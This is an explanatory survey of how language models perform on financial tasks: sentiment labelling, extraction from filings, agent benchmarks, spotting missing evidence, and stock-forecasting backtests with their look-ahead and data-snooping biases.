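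The models trained for a single task clearly beat GPT-4 on headlines and names, which shows that specialising can help when the task is narrow and doesn't change. But such models can do much worse when their training data is less like the test. The model that scored 82.7 at picking out names had trained on financial agreements much like those in the test. The same kind of model scored 17.2 when it trained on ordinary text.

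### Newer comparisons on labelling

On sentiment, small general models have now caught up with some financial ones. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (Bisharat and Hean, 2026) tested 12 methods on the 2,264 FPB sentences on which all the annotators agreed. Qwen 2.5, a general model with 3 billion parameters, labelled 92.1% correctly. FinBERT-Tone, a financial model that had not trained on these sentences, labelled 91.7% correctly, and the difference could be due to chance. Two other financial models scored above 99%, but their developers had fine-tuned them on FPB, so they had already seen many of the answers. Claude Opus 4.5, a far larger general model, scored 93.6%, which was not significantly better than Qwen.

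Bisharat and Hean also checked whether the labels were useful by running the models on 221 earnings announcements by 15 large US companies. Several models' scores were related to whether profits had beaten analysts' forecasts. No model's scores were significantly related to the share price's movement the next day, even for models that were almost perfect on FPB. A model's labels can therefore match expert readers' judgements of a text's tone without giving investors any information the market has missed.

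### Newer comparisons on extraction and reasoning

Financial models do worse on tasks that involve more than choosing a label. *Assessing the Capabilities and Limitations of FinGPT Model in Financial NLP Applications* (Djagba and Odinakachukwu, 2025) found FinGPT close to GPT-4 at classifying sentiment and headlines but well behind it at answering questions and writing summaries. FinGPT's performance also depended on its settings. Cutting the maximum length of its replies from 64 tokens to 34 raised its score at picking out names from 38% to about 69%, because it had less room to add things that were not in the text.

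The fairest test of specialising compares a financial model with the general model its developers started from. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Recognition Is Not Grounding*, did this for four models, using the 2025 annual reports of 90 companies in English, French and Greek. The models had to identify which numbers in a passage were financial figures, recognise the accounting concept that a set of figures shared, find every figure that matched a given concept, and spot which of four extracts was about a different concept. The original model's score is in brackets:

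| Financial model (original model) | Identify figures | Recognise concept | Find every match | Spot the odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1 (Qwen2.5-7B) | 31.1 (39.5) | 82.7 (88.3) | 66.8 (57.0) | 27.5 (30.5) |
| Fin-o1-8B (Qwen3-8B) | 51.0 (70.7) | 87.3 (94.2) | 74.3 (80.4) | 47.4 (68.7) |
| ODA-Fin-RL-8B (Qwen3-8B) | 69.8 (70.7) | 90.6 (94.2) | 81.1 (80.4) | 45.7 (68.7) |
| Plutus-8B (Llama-Krikri-8B) | 12.6 (37.3) | 77.5 (84.1) | 10.7 (44.9) | 27.2 (27.3) |

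All four financial models did worse than the models they were built from on three of the tasks. The only large gain was Fin-R1's, at finding every match. Some of the losses came from answers in the wrong format. Plutus gave no usable answer to 80% of the questions about identifying figures, and most of those replies were empty. Its training seems to have damaged its ability to follow instructions, but may not have erased its knowledge of accounting.

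The choice of original model mattered more than the financial training. Fin-R1 is a financially tuned version of an older Qwen model of similar size to Qwen3-8B, yet Qwen3-8B beat it on all four tasks with no financial tuning. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* found the same pattern when models checked financial documents for errors. It also found that training on related tasks, such as answering questions or classifying text, did not make models better at finding errors.

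Multi-step calculation is harder still. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) asked models to calculate financial indicators from company statements. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model, got 79.6% of single values right when the question included the formula, but 70.1% when it had to fill in a whole table. Models of every size were much less accurate when they had to supply the formula themselves, and those pretrained for finance struggled most with this kind of structured work.

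*RealFin* (2026) removed necessary information from exam questions to test whether models would notice. On the original questions, general models had nearly all the best scores, and some financial models scored zero on parts of a Chinese accountancy exam that required applied knowledge or complex calculation. Financial models did relatively better on the altered questions, where they had about a fifth of the best scores and general models tended to guess.

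### Why better labelling did not bring better reasoning

A model labels a headline in one step, by reading it and picking one of three words. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples teaches it how to tell them apart. Even a small model can learn this, because the skill is mostly applying a labelling convention.

Calculating a company's revenue growth takes several steps. Suppose its report gives revenue of €280 million this year and €250 million last year. The model has to find both figures, check that they cover the same business and the same length of time, choose the right formula and work out that (280 − 250) ÷ 250 is 12%. An error at any step makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each of five steps right 95% of the time will get all five right 77% of the time.

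Sentiment examples give a model no practice at calculation. They train it to reply in one word, whereas models calculate better when they write out their working. In tests by Li and colleagues, asking GPT-4 to show its working raised its accuracy on FinQA's questions about financial reports from 68.8% to 78.0%, still well below the human experts' 91%.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because Fin-R1 was trained specifically to reason about finance and still fell behind newer general models. Reasoning depends on arithmetic, logic and the ability to keep track of a long text, which a model learns mainly in its original training. Developers of general models spend far more on those skills than a financial project can, so each new generation also gets better at finance. Training on a few thousand financial examples adds little to these skills and may weaken them.

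### When a small model is the better choice

Small models still have advantages for simple tasks on large amounts of text. A fund that labels the sentiment of millions of headlines would pay for each one it sent to a commercial model, whereas running a small model on its own computer costs little more for a million headlines than for a thousand. Bisharat and Hean's results suggest that the fund would lose hardly any accuracy with the small model.

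Privacy is another reason, as it is for hospitals. A bank may hold confidential documents about a takeover, and even an investor's questions can reveal what they plan to buy.

A local model also makes results easier to reproduce, because researchers can record the exact version, prompt and settings, then get the same labels years later. Researchers outside Bloomberg could not do this with BloombergGPT.

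As in medicine, a small, open general model has all these advantages too. But not all small models are good enough. Llama 3.2, another 3-billion-parameter model in Bisharat and Hean's test, scored only 82.3%, ten points below Qwen. A firm with a few thousand labelled examples of its own can try several general models as they are, then fine-tune the best one with LoRA and see whether it improves. Users of Finogrid, one of the FinGPT project's platforms, can now choose a commercial general model from OpenAI or the Chinese company MiniMax instead of FinGPT.

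## Tests of financial analysis: filings, calculations and missing evidence

Labelling a headline as good or bad news is a small part of an analyst's job. Much of the rest involves company filings, the reports that listed companies must publish. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) reports that junior finance staff sometimes spend up to 40% of their week gathering data. An analyst may ask a language model to find a figure in a filing, calculate something from it, judge whether the evidence is sufficient and write a conclusion. The later steps depend on the earlier ones and are harder to mark.

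### One question, from the filing to the answer

A sample question in Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) is whether Centene, a US health insurer, had to pay a rebate in 2025 or 2020 and, if not, in which year it came closer. US health insurers must spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums on medical care, depending on the plan, or pay a rebate.

The annual reports give medical costs and premium revenues in millions of dollars:

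- 2020: 86,264 ÷ 100,055 = 86.2%
- 2025: 157,702 ÷ 171,556 = 91.9%

Both ratios are above 85%, the higher minimum, so the company as a whole owed no rebate. It came closer to owing one in 2020, when its ratio was 1.2 points above that minimum.

Using the wrong line item would reverse this conclusion. Centene also reports "premium and service revenues", which came to $103,800 million in 2020. Dividing by that figure gives 83.1%, which is below the 85% minimum and wrongly suggests that Centene owed a rebate, even though the arithmetic is correct and both figures are real.

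Mixing up the years can be just as damaging. A model that swapped the two years' figures would wrongly report that Centene came closer to a rebate in 2025. If it divided 2020 costs by 2025 premiums, it would get a ratio of 50.3%, an error an analyst would probably notice.

Misreading the table's units would not change the ratio, but it would change an amount in dollars. For example, Centene's 2020 medical costs were about $1.2 billion above the 85% minimum. A model that read the table's figures as thousands instead of millions would report about $1.2 million.

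The two ratios also do not fully answer the question, because the rules apply to individual plans and states. Centene's accounts show that it owed $238 million under the minimum-spending rule at the end of 2020 and $294 million at the end of 2025, so it owed rebates on some plans. The sample answer mentions this and received full marks. A careful analyst could defend answering "yes" to this question, although Vals AI says each of its questions has a single, unambiguous answer.

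### FinanceBench

The best-known early test of this kind is FinanceBench, which the evaluation company Patronus AI published in 2023. *FINANCEBENCH*, by Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, describes 10,231 questions about 40 companies listed in the US. Each question has an answer and the page of the filing that supports it. Finding that page is hard because the filings average 143 pages, according to *AgenticRAG* (2026).

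Islam and colleagues thought earlier tests bore too little relation to analysts' daily work, particularly searching for information. They limited each question to one company, partly because the analysts they interviewed mostly asked about one at a time. They also kept the questions fairly simple, to set a minimum standard. *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (2024) sorted 141 of the published questions by difficulty and found that 53 required only a single figure and 47 needed a complex calculation.

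The researchers tested models on 150 questions and checked the answers by hand:

| What the model received | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results from all filings | Llama 2 | 19% | 70% | 11% |
| Search results from all filings | GPT-4-Turbo | 19% | 13% | 68% |
| Search results from the right filing | Llama 2 | 41% | 54% | 5% |
| Search results from the right filing | GPT-4-Turbo | 50% | 11% | 39% |
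| The filing itself | Claude 2 | 76% | 21% | 3% |
| The filing itself | GPT-4-Turbo | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| The pages with the evidence | GPT-4-Turbo | 85% | 15% | 0% |

Patronus AI's *FinanceBench* (2023) reports that GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model, failed on 81% of the questions even with search. Most of those failures were refusals, and it gave wrong answers to 13% of the questions. Llama 2 got the same share right but gave wrong answers to 70%, which makes it much more dangerous to rely on. With a confidence threshold of 50%, the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose adds one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for a refusal. On the 150 questions tested, GPT-4-Turbo would score 9 and Llama 2 would score −75.

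GPT-4-Turbo still got 15% of the answers wrong when it had the right pages, so better search would not have removed every error. Its accuracy also depended on where the question was placed in the prompt. When the model received a whole filing, it answered 78% of questions correctly if the question came after the filing, but only 25% if the question came first.

These models are now obsolete, and newer ones read filings much better. Sporer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, tested 20 models on 2,967 questions about 495 annual reports from around the world. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate, at 88.4%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest hallucination rate, at 0.08%, or about two answers in the whole test.

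### Agents doing analysts' tasks

Each FinanceBench question covers one document, whereas analysts often have to find and combine several. Vals AI and a Stanford researcher built the Finance Agent Benchmark (Bigeard et al.) to test whether models can do this. An agent is a model that can take a series of actions, such as searching and opening documents, before it answers. Each model in the test could search the web, use the US regulator's database of filings, save web pages and look things up in them.

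People with experience at banks and investment funds wrote 537 questions, mostly about documents from 2024 or later, so that models were less likely to have seen the answers in training. The best model in 2025, OpenAI's o3, got 46.8% right. It took about three minutes and cost $3.79 per question, compared with 17 minutes and $25.66 for a human expert. But a user who can't tell which answers are wrong has to check them all, which uses up much of the saving.

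By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 64.4% on a revised edition of the test, according to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026). The model scored 51.5% on version 2, which Vals AI made harder. Version 2 has 927 questions, allows less rounding, requires insights that the questions do not explicitly request, and adds a calculator and share-price data.

Vals AI stopped updating version 2 after 29 October 2026 and replaced it with version 2.1. In the final version 2 table, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.4%, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash with 61.4% and Muse Spark Open with 61.3%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.9% and GPT-6 Astra 53.5%. Price was a poor indicator of quality. GLM 5.3 Flash scored 57.9% at 10 cents a question, while Gemini 4 Argon cost $4.38 a question.

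The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Best score by any model |
|---|---|
| Analysing earnings | 84.8% |
| Extracting and calculating reported figures | 81.8% |
| Adjusting reported figures | 60.5% |
| Comparing the valuations of similar companies | 52.0% |
| Building a financial model | 34.5% |

These scores include partial credit. Vals AI applies several checks to each answer and marks some as dealbreakers because a satisfactory answer depends on them. An answer that fails a dealbreaker scores zero. This is stricter than HealthBench, which has no dealbreakers. The share of answers that pass every check is lower than these scores. Vals AI gives two figures for the best model's share, 50.9% and 55.8%, so even that model's answers are incomplete or wrong almost half the time.

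### FinRiskAtlas: knowing when evidence is missing

The tests so far assume that the answer is in the documents. But someone checking a payment for signs of fraud may find that a vital document is missing, such as proof of who owns the company receiving the money. They should then ask for it before deciding.

*FinRiskAtlas* (Zhong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes this situation in a Chinese-language benchmark released in August 2026. Most of the researchers work at the payments company Ant International. The main test has 9,742 items in 53 groups of tasks. Forty-two groups cover knowledge, such as the rules against money laundering, and 11 cover practical work, such as extracting details from a contract or deciding whether two records describe the same person.

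The researchers organised the test this way because a company cannot use a general score for financial ability to choose a model for a particular job. The results support their reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest knowledge score, 80.7%, but was 18 points behind the best model at extracting information. Nine models each led at least one of the 11 practical tasks.

A separate test, FinRisk-Ask, checks whether a model recognises missing evidence. It uses 680 decision points from 104 real reviews. At each point, the model is given only what the reviewer had at the time, and must either proceed or request one piece of evidence. The reviewers had asked for more evidence at 583 of these points and proceeded at 97.

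A program that always asked for more evidence would agree with the reviewers 86% of the time. To test whether models could tell when the evidence was sufficient, the researchers therefore also averaged two rates: how often a model asked when the reviewer had asked, and how often it proceeded when the reviewer had proceeded. Always asking scores 50% on this measure. The best of the 33 models, Kimi K3, scored only 59.5%, and ten scored below 50%.

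They are much better at knowing what to ask for. The main score in FinRisk-Ask combines how often a model asks with how well its requests match evidence that later proved relevant:

score = share of points where it asked × average quality of its requests.

Ling-2.6-1T came first with 79.8%, partly because it asked at 96.6% of the points where the reviewer asked. The main score multiplies this rate by the average quality of the requests, which was 82.6%. Qwen3.7-Max made better requests, with an average quality of 87.7%, but asked at only 57.8% of the points and scored 50.7%. The main score excludes the 97 points where the reviewer proceeded, and Ling-2.6-1T proceeded at only 7 of them. The score therefore does not penalise needless requests, which would delay customers and waste reviewers' time.

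Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers' choices came from one company and were not always the only reasonable ones. They also asked the models to answer directly, without written reasoning, which may have lowered the scores. The Ling models come from Ant Group, which is related to Ant International, although a DeepSeek model graded the requests.

### Where specialised models rank

FinRiskAtlas included two small models trained for finance. FinR1-7B, apparently the Fin-R1 model from the comparisons in the previous section, ranked 26th of 33 on knowledge, and Dianjin-R1-7B ranked 29th. Both compete with much larger general models, so the more useful comparison is again between Fin-R1 and its original, Qwen2.5-7B:

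| Task | Fin-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Financial knowledge | 68.9 | 63.4 |
| Matching institutions | 82.0 | 78.0 |
| Calculation | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Classifying risk | 29.0 | 53.3 |
| Writing a review opinion | 15.0 | 36.2 |
| Extracting information | 10.0 | 59.1 |

Fin-R1 did better on financial knowledge but worse on eight of the 11 practical tasks. Its very low extraction score may partly reflect answers in the wrong format, which score zero. On FinRisk-Ask, it requested more evidence at all 680 points, so its responses did not distinguish complete from incomplete evidence.

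The Finance Agent results are more encouraging for specialisation. Ling 3.0 Flash Fin scored 54.9%, while Ling 3.0 Flash scored 30.3%. Ling 3.0 Flash Fin ranked 26th of 81 models and cost 4 cents a question, about a hundredth of the leader's price. Its name suggests a version adapted to finance, but Vals AI does not describe how the two models differ. If it was adapted to finance, its gain of almost 25 points is far larger than any that Fin-R1 achieved. The gain might come from practice with search tools and calculators as much as from financial knowledge.

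### Writing the conclusion

The final step is the hardest to mark, because a well-written argument can hide a missing step. For example, Chen and Qu's *InvestPhilBench* describes Warren Buffett's method as six checks in a fixed order, starting with whether he understands the business. Buffett has said that he does not understand drug companies, so anyone applying his method should reject them immediately. A model that goes on to discuss a drug company's share price has failed, however sensible the discussion sounds.

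Chen and Qu found that their overall score largely missed such failures. On questions about the steps of an investor's method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an overall score of 0.93 out of 1, but the best models got only about 77% of the individual checks right. The results are preliminary, and the models had no access to the investors' writings during the test.

Professional analysts still write better full reports than AI systems, according to a test called Deep FinResearch Bench. AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026) reports that analysts averaged 2.84 on a four-point scale, while AI systems averaged 2.31.

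### The errors that matter most in use

Invented figures are the most notorious errors, but they are often the easiest to catch. If a model has to cite a page for every number, a reader can check the page and see that an invented number is not there. Weaker agents sometimes invent the source as well. Bigeard and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick tried to extract information from documents that did not exist.

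Published hallucination rates are hard to compare because researchers define the term differently. *Evaluating Financial Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Gulati, Singhania and colleagues, 2026) counts as a hallucination any numerical claim that does not match official sources, including a real figure assigned to the wrong period. Under that definition, the 83.1% ratio for Centene would also be a hallucination, although every number used to calculate it is in the accounts.

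A correct calculation from the wrong inputs is more dangerous because a simple check of the citations won't catch it. The page exists, the figure is on it and the division is right, so the reader has to check whether the figure is the right one for the calculation. Comparing the result with one the company has published can help. Centene reported a ratio of 86.2% for 2020, so an analyst who looked it up would see that 83.1% was wrong.

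When a document does not contain the answer, there may be no figure to compare. FinanceBench deliberately includes some questions that do not suit the company, such as one about the inventory of a technology firm. The right response is to explain that the question does not apply. Islam and colleagues consider a refusal safer than a wrong answer because it is less likely to mislead the user, but the headline figure of 81% counts refusals and wrong answers together. A refusal on Finance Agent would normally earn no more than a wrong answer, so both tests reward guessing in the way that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

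### How the standards compare with medicine's

Medical tests do more than financial tests to measure what an error might do. NOHARM weights errors by the injury they could cause a patient, but FinanceBench and FinRiskAtlas have no comparable penalty for an expensive mistake. Finance Agent gives some checks more weight, based on their importance to the answer rather than the money a client would lose.

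The loss from a wrong answer is hard to measure because it depends on how someone uses the answer. If an analyst values a company at ten times its annual profit, a $50 million error in the profit becomes a $500 million error in the valuation. The same error in a background note might cost nothing. A benchmark could specify a decision and the amount invested, then calculate the loss from each wrong answer.

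Medical researchers have also compared models with people more carefully than researchers in finance have. Physicians answered some of the NOHARM cases. In finance, Bigeard and colleagues recorded how long experts took but published no accuracy score for them. The Kenyan trial tested whether a model helped clinicians and their patients, but none of these financial tests measured whether analysts make better decisions with a model than without one.

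Commercial interests affect financial tests, as they do OpenAI's HealthBench. Patronus AI charges for access to the full set of FinanceBench questions, and Vals AI sells evaluations to businesses and to the laboratories that develop models, according to Sacra's *Vals AI*. Vals AI therefore ranks products from an industry that includes its customers. This is a reason to want independent checks, though it does not show that the rankings are biased.

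Such checks are difficult because Vals AI keeps most of its questions private. Writing for an investment firm that backs the company, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Investing in Vals* that public questions leak into training data and become targets for developers. Vals AI publishes 27 of its 927 questions, licenses 450 and bases its scores only on the other 450, which it does not release. This makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but outsiders cannot look for mistakes in the questions that determine the ranking.

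## Stock forecasts and trading agents: backtests against live results

Next week's share prices cannot be in a model's training data, so a model asked to forecast them cannot have seen the answers. Live tests are slow, however, so most studies of language models as investors have used backtests on past prices. These backtests have often shown large profits, but most of the models in the best-known live contest lost money.

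### Trading on ChatGPT's reading of the news

In April 2023, Lopez-Lira and Tang reported in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* that ChatGPT's judgement of a headline helped predict the company's share price the next day. The October 2025 version covers 159,137 headlines from October 2021 to May 2024 about 4,123 US companies. Its main model is a fixed version of GPT-4 whose training data ended in September 2021, so the data could not have included the price movements that followed the headlines.

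The researchers told the model to act as a financial expert and classify each headline as good, bad or uncertain news for the share price in the short term. One headline reported that the insurer Cigna had dropped its pursuit of a rival, Humana, and planned a large share buyback. A commercial sentiment score rated this as good news for Humana. GPT-4 rated it as bad, because Humana's shareholders might lose the premium a buyer would have paid.

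The simulated strategy bought shares with good news and sold short those with bad news, meaning it sold borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. Most headlines came out while the market was closed, and for these the strategy traded at the next opening and closed its positions at the end of that day. By the opening, prices had already moved by more than 1% on average in the direction GPT-4 indicated, and an investor who waited for the news could not have earned that part. The strategy could earn only the further drift during the day, which averaged 0.34% a day before costs, with about three-quarters of it coming from short selling.

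Small daily gains compound quickly, but so do trading costs:

| Cost of opening and closing a position | Total return, October 2021 to May 2024 |
|---|---|
| None | about 700% |
| 0.05% | over 300% |
| 0.10% | over 100% |
| 0.20% | no profit |

The strategy replaces nearly all its holdings every day, both the shares it buys and those it sells short. At 0.20% for each side, trading costs about 0.40% a day, more than the 0.34% the strategy earns before costs. The forecasts also worked best for small companies, whose shares are usually the most expensive to trade.

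The April 2024 version of Lopez-Lira and Tang's paper reported a return of over 400% before costs by December 2022. If the two versions are comparable, an investor's money grew about fivefold in the first 15 months and by only another 60% in the next 17. In i3 Invest's *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*, Lopez-Lira said the basic strategy had probably already stopped working.

### The Sharpe ratio and luck

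Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which compares the return with the risk taken to earn it:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − return on cash) ÷ standard deviation of returns.

A strategy that returns 11% a year with a standard deviation of 16% has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 when cash pays 3%. GPT-4's headline strategy had a ratio of 2.97 before trading costs and 1.29 with trading costs of 0.10%.

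A Sharpe ratio measured over a short period is very uncertain. If yearly returns have a standard deviation of σ, their average over *T* years has a standard error of σ/√*T*. Dividing by σ gives the Sharpe ratio a standard error of about 1/√*T*, which is 1 for a single year. A strategy whose true Sharpe ratio is zero therefore has about a one in six chance of showing a ratio above 1 after a year.

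The problem is worse when someone tries many strategies and reports the best. Among 20 independent strategies with no skill, the best will on average be 1.87 standard errors above zero:

| Length of test | Standard error of the annual Sharpe ratio | Expected best of 20 with no skill |
|---|---|---|
| 50 trading days | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 3 months | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 1 year | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 4 years | 0.5 | 0.9 |
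| 16 years | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A researcher who tries 20 prompts on one year of prices could publish a Sharpe ratio of 1.9 even if the model has no forecasting skill. The expected best ratio would be somewhat lower if the prompts led to similar trades, because their results would not be independent. It takes 16 years of returns to distinguish a true ratio of 0.5 from zero at two standard errors.

The strategy in Lopez-Lira and Tang's study had an overall Sharpe ratio of 2.97 over 32 months, which is almost five standard errors above zero, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. This decline is less certain, because the first and last figures cover such short periods that the gap between them is only about two standard errors. Lopez-Lira and Tang call the decline suggestive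 evidence that investors had begun to use such models.

### What the model remembers

In an ordinary backtest, look-ahead bias comes from the data, for example when a simulated investor in January uses a profit figure that the company published in March. A language model can introduce the same bias through what it learned in training, even if the prompt contains nothing from after the simulated date.

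Some researchers consider look-ahead bias a minor problem when the model only judges the tone of news. *ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025) reports that forecasts based on the share of good news produced a Sharpe ratio of 0.51, against 0.30 for the market. It argues that the bias is small because the meaning of language is fairly stable and nobody trained GPT-3.5 on future returns. But a model's judgement of tone can depend on its knowledge of later events. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text up to that year might call it optimistic, while one trained on text about the 2008 crisis might call it negative.

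Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu also tested how much GPT-4o had memorised from the period before its training data ended in October 2023. On some dates it gave the exact level of the S&P 500. They then told the model to ignore all information from after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for those after, so the instruction had no visible effect. For quarters after its training data ended, it was right only 40% of the time.

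A correct answer about a past quarter is not enough to tell whether the model used skill or memory. A wrong answer is no more informative, because the model may have memorised the result and still be imitating a forecaster who does not know it.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, found a way to measure memory separately. They gave Meta's Llama 3.3 a company's name, its stock market symbol and a date, with no news, and asked whether the shares rose or fell that day. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Their recall score, called Lookahead Propensity or LAP, is

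LAP = probability of "up" + probability of "down".

A score near 1 means the model assigns nearly all the probability to one answer, which it can base only on its training. On 29 July 2020, Kodak's shares rose by as much as 318%, a day after the company announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients. Given only Kodak's name, ticker symbol and that date, the model put the probability of "up" at about 99.99%. The average score for 2020 was 0.88. For 7,806 questions about 2024, after the training data ended, no score exceeded 0.0001.

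To see whether these memories affect forecasts, Gao and colleagues had the model rate 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, bad or neutral, then estimated

next-day return = β₁ × forecast + β₂ × LAP + β₃ × (forecast × LAP).

If the model uses only the headline, its forecasts should work equally well whether or not it remembers the day, and β₃ should be zero. A positive β₃ suggests that memory is improving the forecasts. A forecast of good rather than neutral predicted a return 0.21 percentage points higher, and a recall score one standard deviation above average increased that difference by 0.067 points, or about a third.

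Part of this may have another cause, because the days a model recalls tend to be days of dramatic news, when any sensible reading of a headline might predict prices better. Gao and colleagues found no such effect in 2024 and take this as support for their account, but recall scores hardly varied that year, so the test was weak. Stronger evidence for their account is that the model's recalled direction predicted returns in the earlier years even without a headline.

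### Removing names and moving past the cutoff

A model can sometimes use memorised information to identify a company and date even when both have been removed from a text. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu gave GPT-4o transcripts of calls in which executives discuss their company's results, with names, numbers, places and dates removed. From one transcript, the model correctly identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. It identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

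Removing company names from headlines can improve a backtest. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, compared GPT-3.5's trading results on original and anonymised headlines. Within the model's training period, the anonymised headlines did better. Knowing what happened next should have improved results on the original headlines, so they concluded that the model's general knowledge of a company was interfering with its reading of the news, especially for large companies. After the training period, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A change in performance after hiding names cannot isolate look-ahead bias, because it also reflects at least this interference.

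Another approach is to compare results before and after the model's training cutoff. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this for five trading agents, all running on GPT-4o, using shares from the NASDAQ-100. They chose two six-month periods in which the index rose by similar amounts, 13.8% from April to September 2021 and 13.4% from July to December 2024. The agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second period, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

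The paper describes the returns as collapsing to a statistical zero, which overstates falls of that size. Two half-years are also a small sample, since the Sharpe ratio for each has a standard error of about 1.4. All five agents did worse, but they shared a model and a market, so their results are not independent. The explanation is still plausible, because GPT-4o and two other models correctly answered at least 85% of questions about past prices and market events. When the researchers altered the news and prices in the prompt, the agents left between 69% and 82% of their predictions unchanged.

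Financial fine-tuning may make the problem worse. Li, Zeng and colleagues trained two small general models on data about the Dow Jones companies from 2020 to 2022. Accuracy on dates within that period rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. Accuracy fell by about a fifth on data the models had not seen.

### Remedies and their limits

The most reliable remedy is to test a model only on events after its training data ends. But a model with a cutoff one year ago can be tested on only one year of prices, which gives a standard error of 1. By the time four years of such prices are available, investors will probably have moved to a newer model. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu warn against using a small later sample to confirm a backtest, because it often cannot distinguish skill from memory.

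Researchers can instead train a series of models, each only on text up to a given date. The developers of *DatedGPT* checked this by measuring how well each model predicted later text, which became steadily harder after its cutoff. *DatedGPT* (2026) also compares trading results with and without look-ahead:

| Model | Sharpe ratio without look-ahead | Sharpe ratio with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT-instruct | 3.20 | 3.65 |
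| PIT-4B | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| PIT-4B-FT | 0.86 | 1.46 |

The first two models kept most of their performance without knowledge of the future. For the third, look-ahead accounted for about two-fifths of the apparent ratio. These losses are smaller than most of those in *Profit Mirage*, perhaps because PIT-4B has only 4 billion parameters and small models memorise less. A result from a small dated model is therefore weak evidence of how much look-ahead bias affects a large commercial one. Training a new model for every date is also expensive.

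In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026), Li, Wang and Ma of the University of Edinburgh try to suppress what a model has memorised as it answers, without retraining it. Their method, FINCAD, finds a prompt that draws out memorised information, then reduces that information's influence, more strongly for companies and dates where the model seems most confident. They ranked 11 models by their backtests and again by their results after the cutoff. FINCAD raised the correlation between the two rankings from 0.78 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. Even without FINCAD, the backtests were a fair guide to which models were better, though memorisation could inflate all their returns.

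A fourth option is to have the model write a trading program instead of making each decision. Li, Zeng and colleagues built such a system, FactFin, which tests each program on altered versions of market history. They report that its Sharpe ratio after the cutoff was 1.4 times that of the best rival. People can inspect a program's rules, but those rules could still favour certain kinds of shares because they did well in the model's training data.

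Some results hold on later data. Anic, Barbon and colleagues (2025) started with momentum investing, which means buying shares that have recently risen. They asked ChatGPT whether the news about each company supported a further rise, and adjusted their holdings to match. Net of trading costs, this beat the ordinary momentum strategy both before and after the model's cutoff. ChatGPT had a narrower task than a trading agent, because the momentum rule had already picked the candidate shares.

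### FINSABER: longer periods and more shares

Besides memory, a backtest can be inflated by leaving out companies that failed or left the market (survivorship bias) or by trying many versions of a strategy on the same prices and keeping the best (data-snooping bias). Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, found both risks in published tests of trading agents, which often covered less than a year and fewer than ten shares. The test of one agent, TradingAgents, used three shares over three months.

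They built a testing system called FINSABER and used it on two open-source agents, FinMem and FinAgent, which decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold a share. First they repeated a published test from 6 October 2022 to 10 April 2023, running both agents on GPT-4o and adding a typical broker's fees:

| Share | Buy and hold | FinMem as published | FinMem retested | FinAgent retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
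| Tesla | −20.5% | 61.8% | 5.3% | 27.4% |
| Netflix | 43.1% | 36.4% | 16.2% | 25.7% |
| Amazon | −13.3% | 4.9% | −20.1% | 4.3% |
| Microsoft | 21.2% | 23.3% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
| Average | 7.6% | 31.6% | 3.6% | 15.5% |

FinMem's average return fell from 31.6% to 3.6%, less than an investor would have earned by buying and holding the four stocks. FinAgent still beat buy-and-hold over these six months. FinMem averaged 12.0% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which shows how much changing one setting can affect the result of a short test.

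The longer test ran from 2004 to 2024. In each period, the researchers chose from the companies that were in the S&P 500 at the time, including those that later left the market. One method picked five shares at random, and another picked recent winners:

| Strategy | Random shares: return per year | Random shares: Sharpe ratio | Recent winners: return per year | Recent winners: Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
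| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 9.9% | 0.38 |
| ARIMA, a standard statistical forecast | 6.9% | 0.26 | 13.3% | 0.54 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 14.0% | 0.10 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | 3.6% | 0.03 |

These figures are averages over individual shares and periods. FinAgent earned the most from shares that had recently done well, but its advantage after allowing for market risk could easily be due to chance. Compared with holding the shares, both agents did worst in years when the market rose or fell by 20% or more. They invested cautiously in the rising years and lost heavily in the falling ones, when FinMem's Sharpe ratio was −0.97, against −0.28 for holding the shares.

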